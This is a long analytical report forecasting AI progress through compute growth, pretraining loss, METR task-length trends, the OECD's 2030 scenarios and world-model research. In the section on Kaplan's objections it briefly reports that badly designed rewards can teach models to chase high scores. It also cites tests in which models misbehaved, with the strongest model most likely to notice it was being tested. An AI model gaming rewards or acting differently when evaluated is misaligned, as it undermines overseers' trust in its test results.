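The best public experiment on algorithms suggests slower progress than a halving of the compute needed every eight months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains reduced it about 44-fold in six years, which is a halving roughly every 13 months. But the runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than the estimate for GPT-4, so they would have missed most of the gains that appear only at scale. They also couldn't include the companies' secret methods.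 Kaplan's account of Anthropic suggests that progress inside a leading laboratory is much faster.

If training compute grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 13 months, effective compute grows about 24,000-fold in five years. With fivefold annual growth and an eight-month halving time, it grows about 570,000-fold. Under DeepMind's scaling law, 22 per cent of the original reducible error would remain in the first case and 13 per cent in the second, so a forecast of the loss can be roughly right even when the assumed growth rates are badly wrong.

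### From prediction error to abilities

Forecasting a model's loss is of limited use, because no formula predicts which abilities a model will have at a given loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, is the best public record of how loss and abilities have moved together. It reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

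A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent on average (geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means 47 per cent. Nobody could have guessed from those percentages that the first model would be a fluent but unreliable chatbot and the second would solve problems mathematicians had been stuck on for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, objected when the figures came out that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), he thinks they may include some that nobody yet has a test for.

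Epoch AI used a more direct method and extrapolated scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. This works only once models do better than random guessing, because before then there is no trend to extend and no way to tell how much more compute they need. After that, scores usually rise fairly predictably with scale. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, differences in training compute account for about 45 per cent of the variation in scores between models, and other factors account for the rest.

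In September 2025 Epoch AI projected that models would solve SWE-bench, a set of well-defined software problems, in 2026 and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take hours, in 2027. It projected that they could solve FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs itself, "as early as 2027". Epoch AI presented these dates as a minimal baseline and said progress could be faster if compute turned out not to be the main constraint.

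Progress in mathematics was faster than forecast. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two versions do not contain exactly the same problems, but that cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points.

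Epoch AI had also listed "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" among the tasks on which models showed little improvement with scale, though it considered success before 2030 plausible. Models proved such a theorem in 2026, a date that extrapolation could not have predicted because there was no trend to extend.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check many of the answers, which makes reinforcement learning work well. The error on FrontierMath therefore does not imply that forecasts for running a laboratory or negotiating a contract are also too slow. Epoch AI said that its method could not predict when AI would match a skilled person at every cognitive task. Existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that AI finds hardest, and some missing abilities may need new ideas as well as more compute. Congress has asked for forecasts of the technologies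 that could lead to AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, so the Pentagon's committee cannot simply reuse Epoch AI's projections.

### Had pretraining stalled in 2025?

In autumn 2024, news outlets began to announce the end of scaling, reporting that companies were no longer getting enough in return for larger pretraining runs. The reception of OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that the model was widely seen as disappointing and that scepticism about scaling was growing within AI companies.

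Epoch AI tried to distinguish the different things people could mean when they said that AI had "hit a wall". It found little public evidence that the scaling laws had broken down or that lower losses had stopped improving benchmark scores. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 per cent higher than the earlier GPT-4o on GPQA, at a time when a tenfold increase in compute typically brought a gain of about 14 per cent. Epoch AI accepted that each further step was harder because of the money, data, electricity and chips it required.

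Capabilities kept improving. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models' scores rose from about 145 in March 2025 (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 150 that August (GPT-5) and 159 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro). These scores don't show whether better pretraining or something else produced the rise.

OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were released almost three years apart. On this reading, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly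 lower loss.

Raschka concluded from the same chart that pretraining had never plateaued but had become less exciting than the alternatives. The two readings are compatible. GPT-4.5 is evidence that a larger pretraining run still improved predictions, which the sceptics had doubted. But they were right that the models OpenAI was selling showed very little progress in pretraining, because the models that set records in those years had losses close to GPT-4's.

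### The steep fall of 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The scaling law implies that steady growth in compute should produce ever smaller falls, so something else must have changed.

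Short-term forecasts depend heavily on which line is extended. An unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. The company would reach 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's next window, in about two and a half months at the new, steeper rate, but not until spring 2028 at the old one. The steeper line is based on less than a year of data and a handful of models, which is weak evidence for extending it even one more year.

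One explanation, which the forum user gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI then applied that research to compute it already had, the loss would fall quickly for a while and then slow down again. Another explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research, in which case the steep fall could continue.

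The bend may also be partly an artefact, as Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has suggested. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss without changing the model's ability. But that change dates from 2024, so it cannot by itself explain a break in 2026.

Anthropic's record is a partial check on OpenAI's sevenfold jump. Kaplan published it on 4 December 2026, and 机器之心 gives the values, which are comparable only with one another because they come from different text than OpenAI's. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an internal model had reached 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, so Anthropic's losses also began to fall faster, but only by a factor of about two. The true factor may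 be lower, because the last value is for an unreleased model and most of the earlier ones are for released models, which companies finish some time before release. This favours the view that much of OpenAI's jump was particular to OpenAI.

Progress on capability scores has also sped up at different times at different companies. In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Progress at the combined frontier doubled in speed only once, and a different company later took the lead. Anthropic's speed-up may have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, though many people credited it to AI agents that help with research.

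Evidence of acceleration also depends on the test. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

### Kaplan's objections to the measure

Pachocki published the figures to argue that AI companies should adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Loss is useful for this purpose because it covers a wide range of abilities in one number, is not capped at 100 per cent as benchmark scores are, and is available before the reinforcement learning stage begins.

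Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for forecasters is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. 机器之心 reported the scores below, which come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

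| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

There is no stable relationship between a model's prediction loss and its score on the Epoch index. GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. METR likewise found that the Epoch index accelerated much less in 2026 than OpenAI's loss did.

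Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily raise a model's measured pretraining loss without harming the finished product, either by changing how they end a training run or by adding a second training objective. Customers do not pay for pretraining loss, so nobody would complain. This also matters to forecasters, because published losses may stop tracking what models can do once a limit depends on them.

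His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase high scores. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, and misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, as OpenAI does in its own proposal, and neither company's figures come from an outside laboratory.

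Pachocki also concedes, 杨 reports, that nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's sample of code. Until someone can estimate it, forecasters cannot tell from the published curve how much effective compute the next improvement will take. If the floor is 0.65, a fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove almost 40 per cent of the reducible error. By the rule that a hundredfold increase in effective compute halves that error, this would take nearly 30 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall would remove only about 7 per cent of the reducible error and take less than twice as much effective compute.

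### Limits from data and cost

DeepMind's formula requires more text as well as larger models. If developers split a thousandfold increase in compute evenly between the two, they need about 32 times as many tokens, so a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would have to grow to about 320 trillion. Epoch AI found that training datasets had recently grown 2.7-fold a year and that developers might exhaust the public supply of human-written text before 2027.

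It still did not expect data to stop the trend before 2030. Developers can train on images, audio and video, and they can use models to produce new data. In reasoning training, for example, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful attempts. This method uses compute to produce data, but it works best where a program can check the answers. Other fields may need expensive material from specialists, which is another reason to expect uneven progress. Patel and Han's results suggest that developers could also get more out of the text they have, since choosing and cleaning text more carefully brought larger gains in their experiment than six years of better model designs.

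Cost is harder to dismiss as a limit on growth. Epoch AI estimated that, on current trends, the computing cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1 per cent of US GDP in 2025. A single model's share would be in the billions, because a company spreads the cost of a cluster over many models and years of use. Investment has grown two- to threefold a year, and the revenue of the leading AI companies has grown about threefold. If both trends continue, revenue would pass hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030 and could justify the spending.

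That condition is highly uncertain. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break, alongside regulation and shortages of chips or power. Companies also used to increase compute partly by training for longer, but Epoch AI cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. To keep up fourfold growth without longer runs, companies would have to buy more chips each year or get more computation from each one.

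Anthropic's small training runs only partly ease the problem. They make it less likely that the price of one huge run will halt progress, but the company still needs money for the experiments it uses to find better algorithms. If investors pulled back, compute and algorithmic efficiency would probably both grow more slowly, and the figure of 185,000 would be too high for both reasons.

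## What do tests of AI agents predict about longer autonomous work?

METR, the evaluation organisation, measures how large a job an AI agent can finish alone by how long a skilled person would need for the same job. Employers cannot learn this from pretraining loss or benchmark scores. METR calls the result a model's "time horizon", but "task length" is clearer here because forecasts also have horizons. The OECD used the measure to draw curves of AI progress up to 2030, which can already be checked against results from 2026.

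### How METR measures task length

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. All the tasks have clear instructions, and a program scores the results.

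METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience on the same tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate where METR had no usable time. An agent that finishes a two-hour task in ten minutes still gets credit for a two-hour task, because its own speed does not count.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

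p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and h is the agent's 50 per cent task length, the value of t at which p is one half. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent task length, at which p is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR measured a 50 per cent length of 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the 80 per cent length was only 25 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 succeeds at roughly nine in ten ten-minute tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

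An agent with a 50 per cent success rate across a set of tasks may succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the agent always gets right can rely on it for those more than the average suggests, but retrying the tasks it always fails will not help.

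Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50 per cent lengths against release dates on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line. The lengths ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent range of 166 to 240 days. The 80 per cent lengths were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

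*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights the gap between agents' 50 and 80 per cent lengths. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate would fall exponentially as tasks got longer, and its 80 per cent length would be about a third of its 50 per cent length. The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. For many jobs even 80 per cent is too low. METR does not publish lengths for 99 per cent success, since measuring them would require many more very short tasks. GPT-5's fitted curve implies a 99 per cent length of about half a minute, though the curve is least reliable at that end.

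### Results and errors in 2026

In January 2026, the leading model on METR's chart, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks that take people about five hours with a 50 per cent success rate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that month that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although the 95 per cent range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative".

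The range was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January METR (2026) had moved to a larger set, now 228 tasks, but acknowledged that few of them could still challenge the latest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says the number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31, but none took a person more than 30 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

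METR released a new version of its tests on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from the technology news site The Information.

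Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January task set, had already put the trend at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

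The error in any single model's result is large. In March, METR (2026) examined the main sources of error, using Opus 4.6 as its example. The choice of tasks matters most and can shift a result by a factor of two in either direction. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's result from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks at which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The human times are also noisy, since one person's time may be three times too long or too short. This noise probably inflates the results of the strongest models.

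The fitted curve can also produce odd results, because doing better on short tasks can lower a model's 50 per cent length. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's result as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent length fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more successes on very long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50 per cent length but nearly doubled the 80 per cent length, to over two hours.

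The growth rate of time horizons is much more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could make all the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is a little over four months of growth at the current pace, but it would not change the growth rate. The growth rate could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

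A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty varies with the time it takes humans, without assuming the shape of that relationship. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easier range between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and the reasoning models of 2025, so the chart probably overstates progress in those years. This problem does not affect the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

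### The OECD's four curves

Hobbs and colleagues used METR's measure to quantify their four scenarios for 2030. Every curve starts from GPT-5's 137 minutes, and the first doubling takes seven months.

If progress continues, each later doubling also takes seven months, so n doublings take 7n months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, so n doublings take 7 + 7 × 1.3 + … + 7 × 1.3ⁿ⁻¹ = 7(1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3 months. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so n doublings take 70(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. If progress stalls, the length doubles once, to 274 minutes, and stays there.

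The table shows each curve's value after 58 months, which is June 2030 if we count from GPT-5's release. A working month is 167 hours, the figure Kwa and colleagues use.

| Scenario | Doublings in 58 months | Task length in June 2030 | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | never |
| Slows | 4.8 | 62 hours | 2033 |
| Continues | 8.3 | 713 hours | early 2029 |
| Accelerates | 16.7 without a cap | capped at 730.5 hours | mid-2028 |

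The total time in the accelerating formula never passes 70 months, however large n becomes, so the formula gives an infinite task length by June 2031. The OECD caps the length at one month, which the accelerating curve reaches in early 2029. Without the cap, the curve would reach about 250,000 hours in June 2030, or 125 years of full-time work.

That cap is 43,830 minutes, which is every hour of a 30.4-day calendar month, including nights and weekends. A working month is much shorter, and on the continuing curve agents pass it in early 2029, about 15 months before they reach the OECD's cap. The scenario text describes tasks that take a person a month, but 713 hours is more than four months of work.

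The paper contains two other errors. Its text gives the starting point as 217 minutes, while its table gives the correct figure of 137. METR reported 2 hours 17 minutes, so 217 probably comes from writing the 2 and the 17 together. The caption to the chart of the four curves refers to an 80 per cent success rate, but 137 minutes is the length of task that GPT-5 completes 50 per cent of the time. Starting from the correct 80 per cent value of 25 minutes, the continuing curve would reach about 130 hours in June 2030, around three weeks of work. A planner who relied on the caption would expect agents to do jobs five times longer than the trend supports at 80 per cent reliability.

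Measured results are already ahead of the curves. In February 2026, six months after GPT-5, METR's measurement for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, the figure that the UK Government Office for Science cites. The fastest curve was at about 4 hours then and would not have reached 12 until late November. Part of the difference may come from METR's change of task set in January, since the 137 minutes came from the old set. But the low end of the range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, and its result on private tasks alone were both above the fastest curve and the ceiling for stalled progress.

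By the time of METR's November update, the OECD's fastest curve had reached 11 hours, while the best models had reached about 40. Most of the error comes from the OECD's starting rate. The four scenarios cover a wide range of changes in the growth rate, but all start with the same doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 143 days among models from 2024 alone. Starting from 137 minutes and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 41 hours after 15 months, very close to what METR measured.

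METR's chart mostly covers software tasks with answers that a program can check, so it does not show that the world is in the OECD's accelerating scenario, in which AI matches people at most or all cognitive tasks.

### Work that a program cannot score

Ordinary work is less tidy than the tasks Kwa and colleagues used, so they scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR later found that success also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Code can pass every test and still be unusable, for instance because nobody else can follow it.

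METR's human times also come from people who are new to the job. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted. If that ratio holds more widely, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take an employee who already knows the project between two and eight hours. An employer who takes "a working week" to mean a week of an experienced employee's time would expect far too much of the agent.

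The length of tasks AI can complete, and how fast that length grows, differ in other fields. METR found exponential growth in several domains, but expects task lengths across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. For self-driving cars, the length doubled about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow about sevenfold in the OECD's 58 months, compared with about 300-fold for software at seven months per doubling. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

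METR's November update included some work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it for those of a year earlier. Two grades a year apart are too few to project a trend from, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

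### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies now publish some figures on how agents perform in the companies' own research. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

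A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the agents' performance is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. The two posts are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that last days and still fail at about half of those that last a few hours.

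On these figures, the 50 per cent length for research work inside OpenAI is very roughly three hours, between a tenth and a twentieth of METR's estimate of a working week. The difference in speed between newcomers and experienced staff could explain much of this gap, if OpenAI's hours are the time its own researchers would take. Messier tasks could explain the rest.

The gap is far larger at 80 per cent success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the internal figures from OpenAI and Google with task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart. For the same models, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

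Naam's ratios need care because METR did not measure the lengths on one side of his comparison, which come from converting scores on the Epoch index into METR's units. He also discusses the objection that employees sometimes ask for things no agent or person could do, whereas METR can throw out a broken task. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, and its 80 per cent length will be very short however capable it is. This would help explain why the companies' figures differ so much more from METR's at 80 per cent than at 50. A manager deciding whether to check an agent's work, though, may care less about why it fails than about how often it does.

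### Paid projects and programmers' output

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. Human judges decide whether an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

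Such a rise in 13 months is evidence against the idea that agents improve only at tasks with automatic scoring. It doesn't give a doubling time, because the set of projects is fixed and the score can rise quickly as agents pass the difficulty level of most projects, then level off. The index also shows that task length is a poor guide to performance on paid work. GPT-6 Astra handles week-long tasks on METR's chart but scored only about 21 per cent in Anthropic's comparison, which means a client could expect to accept about one in five of its projects.

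*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers working with AI at a company that had ordered them to double their output. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was usable, though developers under such an order may also split their work into more and smaller changes.

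Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and those steps did not speed up as much. A forecast of economic effects that assumes output will grow in line with task length would therefore be far too high, even if the forecast of task length were correct.

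### Extending the trend beyond 2026

Kwa and colleagues originally projected that agents would begin to succeed half the time at tasks that take people a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A working month is about two doublings from the November 2026 task length of 40 hours. The next table extends the trend at the recent rate and at the older, slower one. It assumes that the task length at 80 per cent success is one-fifth of the length at 50 per cent, as in the original data.

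| Milestone on METR-style software tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50 per cent success | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Working month, 80 per cent success | spring 2028 | mid-2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50 per cent success | mid-2028 | early 2030 |

The dates for a working month are reasonable short-horizon forecasts, because the data support both rates and tasks of that length are not far beyond what METR can now measure. The date for a working year is weaker, because it needs more than five further doublings and METR would have to find tasks that long and people to time on them. Some forecasters nevertheless use task lengths on this scale to estimate when AGI will arrive.

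Applying the dates to ordinary work requires a further assumption about how the gap between tests and practice will change. If the research tasks that agents complete half the time inside a company stay 10 to 20 times shorter than those in METR's tests, practice will lag the tests by about three to four doublings in task length. At the recent pace that is 12 to 16 months, and agents would complete half of month-long research tasks in the second half of 2028. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends for tidy and messy tasks, which supports the assumption that the gap will stay constant.

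Naam argues that the gap is widening instead. He found that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If so, adding a fixed delay to the forecast will not correct it, and month-long research tasks could be many years further off than the chart suggests. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish this, especially since employees tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. A company could check whether the gap is widening by running each new model on the same sample of its researchers' past tasks.

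## Would AGI need world models or ideas from cognitive science?

Forecasts based on compute, loss or task length assume that developers will keep improving the kind of model they already have. Some researchers think models of this kind can never become AGI because they learn mostly from text and stop learning after release. If they are right, someone must first find a different design and scale it up, and trends in current models cannot show when that will happen. Section 1535 names world models and cognitive science as two possible sources of such a design.

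### What a world model computes

A world model takes the present state of an environment and a possible action, and predicts the next state:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ the action, M the model and ŝₜ₊₁ the predicted state. Feeding the prediction back into M with another action gives a prediction two steps ahead. A system can therefore predict the results of several plans before it carries one out. Chess programs have planned this way for decades using rules that programmers wrote into them, whereas a world model has to learn its rules from data.

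Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used a world model to control a robot arm. To pick up a cup, the system goes through these steps:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, in which the gripper is holding the cup. An encoder turns this photograph and the current camera image into two grids of numbers that summarise the scenes.
2. The planner draws 800 possible movements at random, none longer than about 13 centimetres. For each one, the world model predicts the summary of the scene after the movement.
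3. The planner measures how far each prediction is from the summary of the goal.
4. It draws new movements close to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The arm makes the winning movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The new image after each movement lets the planner correct for errors in the previous prediction.

### Models that predict summaries

This robot's model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts a compressed summary of the next scene rather than the scene itself. It can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, and focus on things like the path of a moving object. But if the encoder gave every scene the same summary, every prediction would be correct and the model would be useless, so designers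 have to add safeguards that keep the summaries different.

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach a smaller network what a robot arm's movements do. They tested the result in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, which copies recorded demonstrations, and, in one laboratory only, with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia.

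| Task | V-JEPA 2 (two labs) | Octo (two labs) | Cosmos (one lab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement and Cosmos took four minutes. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes this as a 15-fold advantage under comparable conditions, but V-JEPA 2 also tried ten times as many candidate movements in each round, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. The success rates are not directly comparable either, because Cosmos had far fewer candidates to choose from.

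The percentages are rough. The arm succeeded more often at moving the box into place than at grasping it, even though moving it requires grasping it, so chance and the set-up of each task must have mattered a good deal. People did the long-range planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs (object in the gripper, object near its destination, object in place), and the system switched to the next one after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one movement ahead. Looking further ahead is hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

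Newer JEPA models need much less compute. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one with only 15 million parameters that plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, with competitive results on a range of control tasks. However, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the planning results of JEPA models promising but still limited. A JEPA also doesn't produce images of its predictions, so if a robot arm drops a cup, an engineer cannot simply watch what the model expected to happen.

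### Models that generate scenes

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate images of a world that a user or an AI agent can move around in. Given a text prompt, Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second at 720p. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, it builds each frame from up to a minute of earlier detail, and its worlds stay consistent for several minutes. An hour-long task would need 86,400 frames, each depending on earlier ones. When Google opened a prototype to some subscribers in January 2026, it limited each world to 60 seconds, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds* mentions delays in the controls.

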